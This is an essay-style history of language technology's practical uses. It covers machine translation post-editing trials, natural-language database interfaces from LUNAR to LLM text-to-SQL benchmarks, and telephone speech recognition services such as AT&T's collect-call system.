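### The Weidner trial

Meanwhile, companies were selling general-purpose systems to translators and promising large gains in output. In 1985 the Canadian government's Translation Bureau tried one such system, Weidner's MicroCat, for four and a half months. Macklovitch (1991), in *Evaluating Commercial MT Systems*, describes conditions that favoured the system. The six translators were keen to take part and already used word processors, and Weidner trained them and helped choose simple, repetitive texts.

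After ten weeks, four of the six translators were consistently working faster than the rates their managers had reported for them. This seemed to support the vendor's claims, but the reported rates included time spent in meetings and revising other people's work, and any gain might have come from MicroCat's word processor. So the organisers had the same people translate 24 texts with the word processor alone.

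The translators were nearly twice as fast on these texts without machine translation. Working with the system was still 27 percent slower when the count left out the computer's translating time and the time spent on dictionary entries for future texts, and 5 percent slower when it also left out the time spent typing in the originals. These figures cover only the four translators who did best with the system. Post-editing took more than 45 percent of the total time. When the consultant asked all six translators whether they would like to carry on with MicroCat, they declined.

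One of the texts contained a long list of crop varieties. MicroCat's rules required an article before a French noun, so it put "the" before one variety after another, and the translator had to delete each article and correct the capital letters. Church and Hovy point out that a reader might have skimmed past these mistakes.

Church and Hovy used the trial, along with earlier results such as ALPAC's, to argue in 1991 that extensive post-editing, in which a professional turns raw output into a finished translation, was a poor application for the systems of the time. A Belgian estimate from 1979 had put its cost at roughly twice that of human translation. Vendors and some customers reported gains of 30 or 75 percent, and Church and Hovy accepted that post-editing probably saved money in some places, but they objected that buyers could not tell in advance whether it would do so for them.

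METAL provides some contrary evidence. In late 1982 two Siemens editors revised its output at 15 to 17 pages a day, and by mid-1984 the average was over 40. Siemens's editors normally revised 8 to 12 pages a day of human translation, which also required a translator's time. Bennett and Slocum concede that people work faster in a short experiment than in daily work. Also, unlike in Ottawa, nobody timed the editors on human translations under the same conditions. Even so, METAL would pay for itself if each editor revised only 10 to 15 pages a day. With the right texts and a well-stocked dictionary, post-editing may already have been worthwhile.

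### Letting the reader choose

The European Commission had a similar experience with Systran, which Church and Hovy trace to one of the four systems whose output ALPAC had printed. The Commission opened a pilot service in Luxembourg in 1981. Staff translating from French into English could ask for a Systran draft whenever they thought it would help, but few did. Wagner (1985) explains in *Rapid post-editing of Systran* that revisers and readers constantly criticised the translators' work, and that many translators found it slow and tedious to turn the raw output into something they would put their names to.

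From May 1982 the service let people who requested a translation choose a rougher version sooner, with a label stating that it was machine output edited in haste. Post-editors fixed only what hindered understanding, never spent more than half an hour on a page, and could manage four pages an hour on screen. Wagner compared the work to Scrabble, because post-editors had to make a meaning from the words already on the page. Thirteen of the 35 translators volunteered. All thirteen were experienced, and none later withdrew. No user complained about the quality.

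Rapid post-editing had a clear use, and the people who tried it liked it, but few people used it. In the first eight months of 1983 it accounted for 4 percent of the division's French-to-English work, while full post-editing, which translators were supposed to dislike, accounted for 12 percent. Wagner suggests that most Commission staff could read French anyway, so few needed the service. Many who ordered translations also passed them on to national representatives, and hesitated to send out rough ones.

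Demand for raw machine translation grew much faster once staff could get it more easily. Senez (1995), in *The Use of Machine Translation in the Commission*, reports that the Commission ran 4,000 pages through Systran in 1988 and 140,000 in 1994, after a publicity campaign and improvements to its computer network. By then staff could order a translation by internal email, and about 80 percent of the 2,500 users worked outside the translation service.

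Better translation can explain only part of a 35-fold increase. Hutchins (1999), in *Retrospect and prospect in computer-based translation*, judged that raw output had not improved greatly since the 1970s and still contained wrong pronouns, wrong prepositions and garbled syntax. The increase is therefore good evidence for Church and Hovy's view that changing the application can achieve more than improving the system. It also shows how much use depended on convenience, because a Commission official in 1988 could have had the same need for a rough translation without knowing how to get one.

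### Kay's workstation

The linguist Martin Kay thought the developers had chosen the wrong part of the job to automate. He had seen American offices where a computer mangled a text and people then corrected it with coloured pencils and retyped it. The computer was used for translation, the hardest step, but not for the easy ones. In *Operations*, Kay (1976) proposed starting with a screen, a keyboard, an editing program and a dictionary. The computer might also scan ahead and list the words likely to cause trouble.

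Kay developed the idea in a 1980 paper, *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, which a journal later reprinted (Kay, 1997). His "translator's amanuensis" would begin as a word processor with a few extra features. As translators came to trust it, it would take over more of the work, and might one day do the translating as well.

By 1991 a Canadian government research centre was planning a modest set of computer tools for the Translation Bureau's 900 full-time translators. The set included ordinary office software, a terminology database on CD-ROM and a program for French verbs. Church and Hovy thought a tool for retrieving old translations would be especially useful, because the Bureau kept retranslating annual reports that had hardly changed since the year before.

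That tool is a translation memory. It stores each sentence with its translation and, when a similar sentence comes up, shows the translator the earlier translation. Several companies sold workstations with translation memories in the early 1990s. *Twenty years of Translating and the Computer* (Hutchins, 1998) describes a profession that was largely hostile to automation in 1978 and was using such tools profitably twenty years later. Kay seems to have been right about the order, since translators accepted computers that saved them typing and searching well before most accepted machine drafts.

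### Statistical translation, neural translation and language models

TAUM's linguists had written their rules by hand. Around 1990 researchers at IBM began to estimate translations from existing ones, mainly the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Given a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of the French sentence *f* given *e*. Suppose the French is *thé fort*. "Strong tea" and "powerful tea" might both match it well, but "strong tea" is far more common in English, so the program would choose it. In an early test, which Church and Hovy cite, a researcher needed 776 keystrokes to repair the program's translations and would have needed 1,916 to type them from scratch. Keystrokes are an imperfect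 measure because they leave out the time spent reading and thinking.

The part of the program that supplies P(*e*) is a language model. Early ones counted n-grams, or runs of a few words, to estimate which word would come next. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) dates the first era of large language models to 2005, when researchers began building very large n-gram models for translation. These models made the output more fluent, but a word ten words back could not affect the choice of the next one. They would have been little help in translating "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story, which mentions the toy box well before the pen.

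Neural translation, which the large online services adopted from about 2016, largely removed this limit. A neural network converts the whole source sentence into numbers and produces the translation a word at a time, using the source sentence and the words it has already produced. Today's general language models work in much the same way, but they can take in a whole document and follow instructions. A translator can supply a client's glossary and last year's manual and say who will read the translation. A user can now put into a request much of what TAUM's linguists put into a dictionary over several years.

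Saphra and colleagues maintain that realistic evaluation is still an open problem. Fluent output does not make it easier. Kostrewski and Taylor (1982), in *Discussion on Session 3*, record that when Commission staff discussed Systran in 1981, one complained that it had turned "American Bible Society" into "American Society Bible", an error any reader would notice. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Machine Translation* found that commercial neural systems often mistranslated the names of people and companies, even some of the largest Chinese firms. Readers cannot detect such errors from a fluent translation alone.

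### Post-editing becomes ordinary work

Since the mid-2010s most translation agencies have made post-editing a standard part of their work. According to the trade magazine tcworld, an unaided translator produces about 2,000 words a day, one with a translation memory as much as 5,000, and one who also uses machine translation 7,000. The magazine also reports that neural translation cuts companies' costs by 40 to 60 percent.

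A translator who already has a translation memory gains 40 percent from the machine. A vendor would naturally compare 7,000 words with 2,000, which gives a gain of 250 percent. The Ottawa organisers asked for their 24 extra texts to avoid this mistake. The tcworld figures are also round numbers for no particular kind of text, so they are a poor guide to what an agency would gain on, for example, contracts.

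Post-editing can save the client money without raising the translator's pay. Agencies frequently pay less per word for it than for translation. If the rate falls by 40 percent, someone who used to translate 2,000 words a day must edit about 3,300 to earn the same, and if it falls by 60 percent, 5,000. A text with a poor machine draft can then lose the translator money even if the agency still makes a profit. Church and Hovy asked whether an application attracted its intended users. The translators of 1985 could decline to continue, but a freelancer whose clients now send only machine drafts has less choice. The spread of post-editing is therefore weaker evidence that translators like it than the thirteen volunteers in Luxembourg were.

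Church and Hovy's verdict on post-editing was reasonable for 1991, although METAL suggests it was too general. It no longer holds, mainly because the drafts have improved; the task is the same one that Weidner's translators turned down. Machine translation had grown at the Commission earlier, without much improvement in quality, because it was put to a more suitable use. Poor systems were therefore worth having for an easier use before better systems made the harder task of post-editing practical.

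LILT, a translation company, says that the US National Weather Service now uses its neural system to translate forecasts and warnings into several languages, including some the service had not offered before. The system suggests translations for linguists to approve or edit, and learns from their corrections. It covers far more than METEO did, and adding a language to METEO would have required new rules and a new dictionary. But METEO's translators could leave most sentences alone because it was built to reject anything outside its patterns, whereas a neural system translates almost any sentence fluently, so someone has to decide which translations to check.

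This also limits how much time better drafts can save. Wagner divided a post-editor's time into correcting simple mistakes, correcting serious ones, looking things up, and deciding whether a passage was acceptable. Language models have greatly reduced the time spent on corrections. But however good the draft is, a post-editor who is unsure of a term in a steel research report still has to look it up or ask the author, and one working on a maintenance manual still has to check that "this valve" is the right valve.

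## Asking databases questions in plain English

Since the 1960s, developers have tried to let people question databases in ordinary English, and wrong answers have been hard to spot throughout that time. A manager who asks a company database how many parcels arrived late last month usually has nothing to check the number against, unlike a translator, who can compare a machine's draft with the original.

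Databases normally take requests in a formal query language, most often SQL, where each request has one exact meaning. A natural-language interface translates an English question into a query and runs it. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) explains the task with two small tables.

| Employee | Department | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | sales | 2317 |
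| Richardson | accounting | 2554 |

| Department | Manager | City |
|---|---|---|
| sales | Ferguson | London |
| accounting | Richardson | Bristol |

Suppose a user types "List each employee's manager." Neither table holds the answer by itself, so the interface must find the columns that "employee" and "manager" refer to, and the column that connects them. The query is:

```
SELECT employees.employee, departments.manager
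FROM employees JOIN departments
ON employees.department = departments.department
```

The first line lists the columns to show, and the second lists the tables. The third pairs rows only when the department is the same. The database returns Thompson with Ferguson, and Richardson with Richardson. The last pair is correct according to the tables, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know whom Richardson reports to.

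The simplest early interfaces matched patterns. If a question contained "capital" followed by the name of a country, the program looked up that country's capital and ignored the other words. More elaborate interfaces analysed the question's grammar and used rules to turn each part into part of a query.

Both kinds could misinterpret ambiguous questions. "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?" may mean women who belong to a minority, or everyone who is in either group. If a program uses the narrower meaning, it lists applicants who do know Fortran, and nothing suggests that anyone is missing. Other mistakes are obvious, as when a user asked one pattern-matching system for "titles of employees in los angeles" and it interpreted "in" as the postal code for Indiana and listed the state where each employee worked.

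### LUNAR and the geologists

The best-known early interface was LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues built with NASA's support so that geologists could search the chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) gives the example of a geologist who wants the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks. The database listed aluminium as AL203 and the rocks as TYPEAS, but the geologist was not supposed to need these codes. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical measurements.

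The team demonstrated a preliminary version of LUNAR in 1971 at the second Lunar Science Conference, where geologists asked it 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. It answered 78 percent correctly. It failed on 12 percent because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and on 10 percent because it could not analyse or interpret the question. Fixing the clerical errors would have raised the score to at most 90 percent.

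This was a much fairer test than the 1954 translation demonstration, because the geologists received no instructions about wording and the team typed in their questions exactly as asked. But the team left out questions about anything the database did not contain, as well as comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The geologists were also a favourable sample, because they knew what a rock analysis would include and used the same technical words as the people who had compiled the data. Vice reports that LUNAR had much more trouble with questions from non-geologists. Woods adds that it never had a full test in everyday use, so nobody found out how well it would have worked for a geologist after the first few questions.

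### Habitability

Three years before the demonstration, Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, had named the quality such a system needs. A language is habitable if its users can say what they want without straying into sentences it does not allow. An interface to a moon-rock database can do without most of English, because its users will not ask about unrelated subjects. But Watt argued that even the English appropriate to a single subject is too large to cover, partly because people do not speak in textbook sentences and rely on the situation to make their meaning clear. A designer therefore has to leave out many reasonable ways of asking a question, and try to choose ones that users will not miss.

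Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that MASQUE, an experimental system of the 1980s, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering". Anyone who saw it answer the longer question would expect it to answer the shorter one. MASQUE may have covered more English than many simpler systems, but no user would think to check for this limit.

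### INTELLECT, Q&A and the forecasts of 1985

INTELLECT, the first notable commercial interface, let people question databases on mainframe computers. Larry Harris's company, Artificial Intelligence Corporation, began selling it in 1981. Tim Johnson of Ovum, a London research firm, surveyed the industry in 1985. He reported in *Natural Language Computing* that INTELLECT had averaged about 70 installations a year up to 1984 and that the rate had since doubled. Mainframe interfaces typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. One customer, the manufacturer PPG, estimated that it was handling 300 to 500 queries a day.

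Johnson expected interfaces like this to be "a standard option" for database software by 1987. According to a review by Jones (1986), the report *Natural Language Computing* projected that the whole American market in language products, including translation and dictation, would grow from $15 million in 1985 to $420 million in 1990, a 28-fold increase, and to $1.5 billion in 1995.

In the report, Johnson thought users would accept an interface only if it could analyse at least 90 percent of their queries, and warned that an ambiguous question might produce a command that was "not what they think they are getting". Johnson also thought customers needed an enthusiast on the staff to find out how the system could be useful and teach everyone else, or it might soon fall into disuse. But Johnson expected each generation of products to reduce these problems.

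One of Johnson's own examples shows why these problems were hard to solve. To show how concise English is, the report sets a question about how last month's sales compared with the forecast "for people under quota in New England" beside a formal query several lines long. The English is shorter partly because it leaves out details, such as whether "under quota" refers to the month or the year. The formal query compares each person's sales for the year so far with a field called "82-QUOTA", and the month in question is July. If that field held the quota for the whole year, nearly the entire sales force would have been under it and included in the manager's report.

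That September, Symantec released a cheaper product, Q&A, which cost $299 and ran on IBM personal computers. Symantec's founder, Gary Hendrix, recalls in *Bringing Natural Language Processing to the Microcomputer Market* that he had wanted to bring LADDER, a research system from SRI International, to small computers. Q&A combined a filing system, a report generator, a word processor and a spelling checker with an "intelligent assistant" that accepted commands in English. Within a year it was selling thousands of copies a month and ranked third on a large distributor's list, behind dBASE III and Lotus 1-2-3.

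These sales are weak evidence of demand for an English interface. In *Q&A*, Hendrix (1986) reports that about half of active users in informal polls used the assistant regularly, while many used the product mostly for word processing. At least 10 percent of the customers polled avoided the assistant because the lessons for teaching it new words intimidated them. Hendrix concluded that users do not care about natural-language interfaces and just want to get a job done. Those who used the assistant were more forgiving than Hendrix had expected, and were often content to find any English phrasing that worked. Q&A also stated in English what it was about to do before acting on a request, so users could catch a misreading.

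Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote that, a decade after Ovum's forecast, several interfaces were on sale, including INTELLECT and Q&A. Some were reportedly doing well, but people still regarded them as research projects or exotic products. IBM withdrew its own interface, LanguageAccess, in 1992. INTELLECT's maker began to play down its image as an artificial intelligence specialist after 1986, according to Tech Monitor, and Symantec, which made Q&A, became a seller of system utilities. Ovum admitted its mistake in Language Industry Monitor's *A Reply from Ovum* (1992), and said that promising research takes "not years but decades" to become a product.

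The case fits poorly with the argument about clear uses. Johnson had been surprised to find how distinct and well defined the applications of language technology were, and "get figures out of a database" is a fairly definite task. But a manager at the keyboard had one particular question, and could not tell in advance whether the system would answer it.

### Forms, menus and what users could not see

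Androutsopoulos and colleagues collected the complaints that explain this. Users found it hard to learn or remember which questions an interface could handle. They expected too much after one success, as with MASQUE, and a single failure could discourage them from asking questions that would have worked. When the interface rejected a question, they also learned little about what had gone wrong, so they would keep rephrasing a question about salaries when the database contained no salaries, or give up on a question that only needed different wording. And because the program seemed to understand English, they assumed it also had common sense and could draw conclusions, abilities that most of these systems lacked. Users of spoken assistants later had much the same trouble.

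Forms avoid these problems by showing their limits. Someone who wants to know Thompson's manager types "Thompson" into a form with boxes for employee, department, phone and manager, and the system fills in the rest. The form has no box for salary, so users know not to ask for it. Texas Instruments tried to get the same benefit while keeping the English. Users of its product NaturalLink built questions by choosing phrases from menus, and a grammar limited them to combinations the system could carry out. Johnson noted that this showed people everything they could do "rather than leaving that to their imagination".

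Forms and menus become clumsy for some questions that are easy to say, such as "Which department has no programmers?", because users fill in a form by describing what is there, not what is missing. In one experiment that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe, 55 people, from novices to programmers, tried SQL, a graphical tool and an English interface. None of the three was best overall, but the English interface seemed better for combining many tables and for questions unlike those in the training session. It evidently worked well enough to be useful, at least after training, so poor performance alone does not explain why so few offices adopted it. Forms were also easier to set up, since software could generate them largely automatically, while an English interface needed lengthy configuration for each database.

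### Language models that write SQL

Language models have made most of that configuration unnecessary. A typical system gives the model the user's question, a description of the tables and columns, and a few sample questions with their queries. The model writes the SQL, and the system checks that the query runs. Nobody has to write a grammar or enter every phrase in a dictionary, and either version of the question about the Baltic works.

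Researchers measure this ability, called text-to-SQL, on benchmarks that pair questions with reference queries written by people. Graders usually run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results. Spider, from 2018, is the older standard. BIRD covers 37 subject areas and often supplies a hint about what a term means. Spider 2.0 resembles office work much more closely. Its databases come from real applications and often have over 1,000 columns, and many of its answers exceed 100 lines of SQL. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 86.6 percent of Spider but only 10.1 percent of Spider 2.0, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site. The benchmark's original paper, also called *Spider 2.0*, reported 21.3 percent for its own best system.

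By May 2026 the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, was 90.31 percent. Much of the progress comes from the software around the model. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored about 26 percent with the benchmark's standard program and 61 percent inside a system built by the Chinese company Meituan. A firm that knows only which model a product uses therefore doesn't know much about how well the product will query its database.

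The scores are only as reliable as the reference answers, and many of these have been wrong. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts check examples with the help of an AI reviewer and found faults in 263 of 498 from BIRD's "Mini-Dev" set (52.8 percent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8 percent). One BIRD answer equated "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. Others calculated patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. A Spider 2.0 answer swapped latitude and longitude. The count also includes questions with more than one reasonable meaning, so some of the examples counted as faulty had a defensible answer.

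Comparing results can also let a wrong query pass. One BIRD reference query looked for the slowest lap in a motor race by sorting the times as text, which puts an eleven-minute lap before a two-minute one because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the data was long enough to expose the mistake, so Jin and colleagues added one.

They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 systems. A system called CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh. With only 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, but a buyer would still have had little reason to trust the original ranking. Even the corrected ranking may not carry over to a large company's data, since a version of CHESS using GPT-4o scored 1.28 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow.

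It is unclear how much these faults affect the 90 percent score, because XLANG Lab updated its reference queries in October 2025 and Jin and colleagues had checked an earlier version. If many errors survived the update, a high score would partly reflect skill at guessing what the annotators had done. For example, seven of the questions Jin and colleagues examined required the system to delete quotation marks from its output, but none included that instruction.

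### Wrong answers that look right

Benchmarks also leave out the person who has to decide whether to believe the answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 BIRD questions. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial product built on GPT-4o and could read and edit the queries it produced. The product's users took 31 percent less time per question but got 46 percent right, compared with 64 percent for those who wrote their own. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and it shrinks to 14 points if one user whose system kept timing out is excluded. Both groups produced between four and five correct answers an hour. Current models would probably do better, and the questions came with hints that helped both groups.

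One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the product's ten users submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam", so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. Of the product users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries like this, which ran normally and returned a believable result. The users' satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy, since 10 of the 23 tasks during which they expressed approval ended in a wrong answer.

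But people who wrote SQL by hand made the same kind of mistake. Of their 43 wrong answers, 26 looked plausible, which is a slightly larger share. So the study does not show that language models make errors harder for SQL users to notice. The greater change is probably for people who cannot read SQL. Interfaces of the 1980s rejected many of their questions, which was annoying, but at least they knew they had no answer. A language model accepts nearly any phrasing and nearly always produces a query that runs, so it is harder for these users to see when the database lacks the data they need. If it has no salaries, for example, the model may use a column of pay grades or budgeted costs instead, and the user may never find out.

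These users also have the most to gain from an English interface, and many would be unable to query databases without one. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite an earlier study in which people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with an English interface, but only 56 with a tool based on filters.

One response is to go back to refusing some questions. *Never the Number* (2026) describes GROUNDER, a production system that answers only questions matching prepared templates and declines the rest. It uses a language model only for work that cannot affect whether the answer is correct. Like METEO with its weather forecasts, it limits what it accepts so that people can rely on the results, and its users again have to put up with rejected questions.

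Another approach is to explain each query in plain English, as Q&A did in 1985. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that a recent research system, SQLucid, combined such explanations with highlighting and direct editing, and that its users got 85 percent of tasks right, compared with 56 and 67 percent with two earlier tools. The explanation has to describe the query, because just repeating the question can hide a mistake. Many readers would notice the mistake in "authors whose names contain the letters Adam" but not in "authors named Adam".

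## Speech recognition: a research programme of the 1970s and a telephone service of the 1990s

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, doubted that researchers knew how to make a program recognise spoken words or had a good reason to try. He wrote "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, he called general-purpose recognition far away and special-purpose recognition "severely limited".

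Pierce's scientific complaint resembled Bar-Hillel's about translation. People hear less than they think and guess the rest from what they know. Furui (2015) recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever people said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He thought researchers were meanwhile building elaborate systems and learning nothing certain from them.

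Pierce also could think of no economically sound use for the existing systems, the best of which he put at about 95 percent correct, for small vocabularies and few speakers. He compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Bell Laboratories, where he was a senior manager, stopped its work on speech recognition for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT revived it.

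### Harpy and the written targets

ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, nevertheless began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research in 1971. Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The planners set requirements for a successful system, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, first demonstrated in September 1976, met them.

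| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Many speakers | Five speakers |
| 1,000-word vocabulary | 1,011 words |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

A semantic error changes the meaning of the request, so confusing "a" with "the" would usually not count. The steering committee's report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91 percent.

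Harpy's users asked for documents. Before anyone spoke, the developers combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the ways neighbouring words run together into a single network. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Suppose, to simplify, that the only permitted sentences are "Show papers on chess", "Show papers on cheese" and "Stop". Harpy would recognise a request as follows:

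1. It divides the sound into short segments and compares each with stored examples of the speaker's sounds.
2. It follows all three paths from the start and scores how well each matches the first segment.
3. It drops any path that scores much worse than the best one, and keeps the near misses. "Stop" may survive an unclear first sound but not the vowel after it.
4. It repeats this for each segment, and at the end it chooses the complete path with the best score.

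This method is called beam search. Harpy kept the paths that scored close to the best one, so one unclear sound did not ruin the result, and it dropped the rest to keep the number of paths manageable. The grammar also greatly narrowed the choices. It allowed about 33 next words at an average point in a sentence, so Harpy rarely had to choose among all 1,011.

The conditions were also favourable, since the speakers used a close-talking microphone and had each recorded 20 to 30 sentences beforehand. When Reddy and colleagues tested Harpy on strings of digits, it got 2 percent of the words wrong. The error rate rose to 7 percent when the stored sounds were not fitted to the speaker and ten of the twenty speakers were new. Over the telephone it reached 11 percent.

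### Why the funding fell

Reddy was proud that a five-year prediction in artificial intelligence had come true "on time and within budget", but the government funded far less speech research over the next decade. Church and Hovy draw on a 1977 review by the speech scientist Dennis Klatt to explain that the programme's real objective was a breakthrough that would lead to practical communication between people and machines. Harpy exceeded its specific targets, but this did not matter without the breakthrough. They add that the programme left no system that stayed in use as Systran did.

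The linguist Mark Liberman blames Pierce instead. He says the ALPAC report and the 1969 letter together caused a funding drought in translation and speech recognition from 1975 to 1986. Pierce's views may well have influenced sponsors, but they can't be the whole explanation, since ARPA started the programme two years after the letter and paid for all five years of it.

Church and Hovy's account fits the order of events better, but "breakthrough" is vague, and Harpy had more definite practical problems. Processing one sentence cost about $5, even though the user could have typed the request. Harpy also accepted only an artificial grammar, and the targets did not require testing whether people searching for documents could keep to it. Hearsay-II, a sister system, made semantic errors in 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one. ARPA's test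 was precise, but it did not specify who needed the system or how an error would affect them, and in that sense the programme had no clear use.

The techniques of the 1970s research programme outlasted its systems. Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, had represented speech with a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from one sound to the next. Rabiner's *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications* (1997) lists a later form, the hidden Markov model, and beam search among the field's established methods.

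### Finding "collect" in a sentence

Telephone companies had a more definite problem. At the end of 1978, about 60,000 operators in the United States handled more than 13 million long-distance calls on an average business day. Many callers needed an operator only to arrange who would pay for the call. In 1985 AT&T began studying whether a machine could do this by recognizing five spoken terms: "collect", "calling card", "person-to-person", "third number" and "operator".

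*Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) describes a typical collect call, which the recipient pays for. The machine asks what kind of call it is, and the caller says "collect". It then records the caller's name, dials the number, plays the recording and asks the recipient to say "yes" to accept the charges. Because the machine only plays the name back, it never has to recognise it, whatever the name is.

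In about 20 percent of responses in the early trials, however, callers said one of the five terms with background noise or other words, as in "I want to make a collect call please". Most recognisers of the time treated all input as a word from their list. AT&T's solution was word spotting, which Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues (1990) described in *Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models*. They built statistical models of the five terms, other speech and background sound. The program then found the sequence of models that best matched the whole response. In the example above, the sequence would be other speech, "collect", then other speech.

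The method recognised 99.3 percent of terms spoken alone and 95.1 percent of those inside longer responses. If a fifth of callers add other words, the overall rate is 0.8 × 99.3 + 0.2 × 95.1, or about 98.5 percent. This figure excludes callers who say nothing or say something unrelated.

AT&T tested the service in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville in 1991 and 1992. Wilpon reports that recent trials with word spotting automated about 95 percent of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition, which is a more flattering measure than the share of all calls. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992), the company says that four out of five users in its Dallas test rated the service good or excellent. Callers could reach a person at any time by saying "operator". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug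 On Technology*, an operator also came on the line whenever the computer could not interpret a phrase or noise.

*Speech and Language Processing for Next-Millennium Communications Services* (Cox, Kamm and colleagues, 2000) reports that by 2000 the service was handling more than 1.3 billion recognition attempts a year, with a word error rate of 0.3 percent, and saving AT&T over $300 million a year. The number of calls was lower, since a collect call needs at least two attempts, one for "collect" and one for "yes". The savings are AT&T's own estimate, but they are plausible. The company had planned to cut 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operators, and $300 million divided among 6,000 jobs is $50,000 a year per job.

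Those operators bore much of the burden. Their union campaigned against the system, and one local president asked who would provide a calm voice in an emergency. AT&T replied that people in trouble would dial 911 or a local operator. Wilpon acknowledged that the benefits of such services generally go to the company, so callers may have little patience with mistakes.

### The price of a failed call

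The service could have paid for itself with much worse recognition. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator costs 40 cents a call and the machine 5 cents, and that the machine completes only 60 calls in 100 and passes the other 40 to an operator.

- Operators alone: 100 × $0.40 = $40
- Machine first: 100 × $0.05 + 40 × $0.40 = $21

If *p* is the share of calls that the machine completes, *m* its cost per call and *c* the operator's, the average cost per call is *m* + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is less than *c* when *p* is greater than *m*/*c*. Here *m*/*c* is 12.5 percent, so the machine breaks even if it completes one call in eight.

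The calculation assumes that the machine detects its failures. A consultant quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* pointed out that someone asked to accept a collect call might answer "I don't know", and the system would hear the last word as "no" and hang up. If two of the 60 completed calls go wrong in this way, and each costs $2 in refunds and annoyance, the total rises from $21 to $25. Ten such calls would raise it to $41, and the company would have done better to keep its operators. It was therefore more important to AT&T that the recogniser could detect when to give up than that it could complete every call.

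AT&T saved money because its operators dealt only with the calls that the machine passed on, and those calls cost little more than before. TAUM-AVIATION and MicroCat could not save money this way because a person had to go through everything they translated.

Digits were harder. NYNEX, a regional telephone company, asked callers to say the number they had dialled, and *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) analysed 1,636 responses. A third contained no speech, and 14 percent contained extra words. Among the 881 responses with only digits, the recogniser got 85 percent of single digits right but only 49 percent of complete numbers, so about 430 of the 1,636 responses produced a usable number.

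Rabiner warned against building a credit-card service until the error rate per digit was below 0.5 percent. Even at that rate, about 8 percent of 16-digit numbers would contain a mistake if errors were independent (1 − 0.995¹⁶). AT&T's own card service, which began accepting spoken numbers in 1994, recognized over 97 percent of card numbers correctly. Cox and colleagues say accuracy came close to 100 percent after the service checked each result against the list of real accounts, since a misheard number rarely matches one.

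A clear use and good recognition were not always enough to sell a speech service. Several companies sold voice dialling, which let customers say "Call home" instead of entering a number. Wilpon reported that NYNEX expected more than 10 percent of its customers to sign up. These services generally recognised over 95 percent of names, but Cox and colleagues describe their market success as very limited. Each service worked in only one setting, such as at home or on a mobile phone, so customers had little reason to change how they dialled.

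Wilpon judged that Pierce had been right about general transcription but had failed to foresee that small vocabularies would be valuable. NTT had shown this as early as 1981 with Anser, a telephone banking service that recognised 16 words. It succeeded partly because more than 80 percent of Japanese telephones had rotary dials, so most customers had no keys to press. Later, when Anser was handling 360 million calls a year, only about a quarter of customers chose to speak.

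### Shared tests

The American government resumed funding speech research in 1986, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at ARPA (by then called DARPA), tied the money to regular shared tests. Every team worked with the same data, and a neutral government laboratory scored the results. The tasks were narrow and included requests to a naval database and, from 1990, spoken questions about airline flights. Other researchers measured progress on recognising strings of spoken digits.

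The usual score is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The tests let sponsors see progress without relying on demonstrations, and showed researchers which methods worked. Some researchers complained at first about being tested twice a year, but soon they were testing themselves every hour. Teams without government funding also joined. Church and Hovy thought the field had gained a good public image by accepting restricted tasks and reporting modest results.

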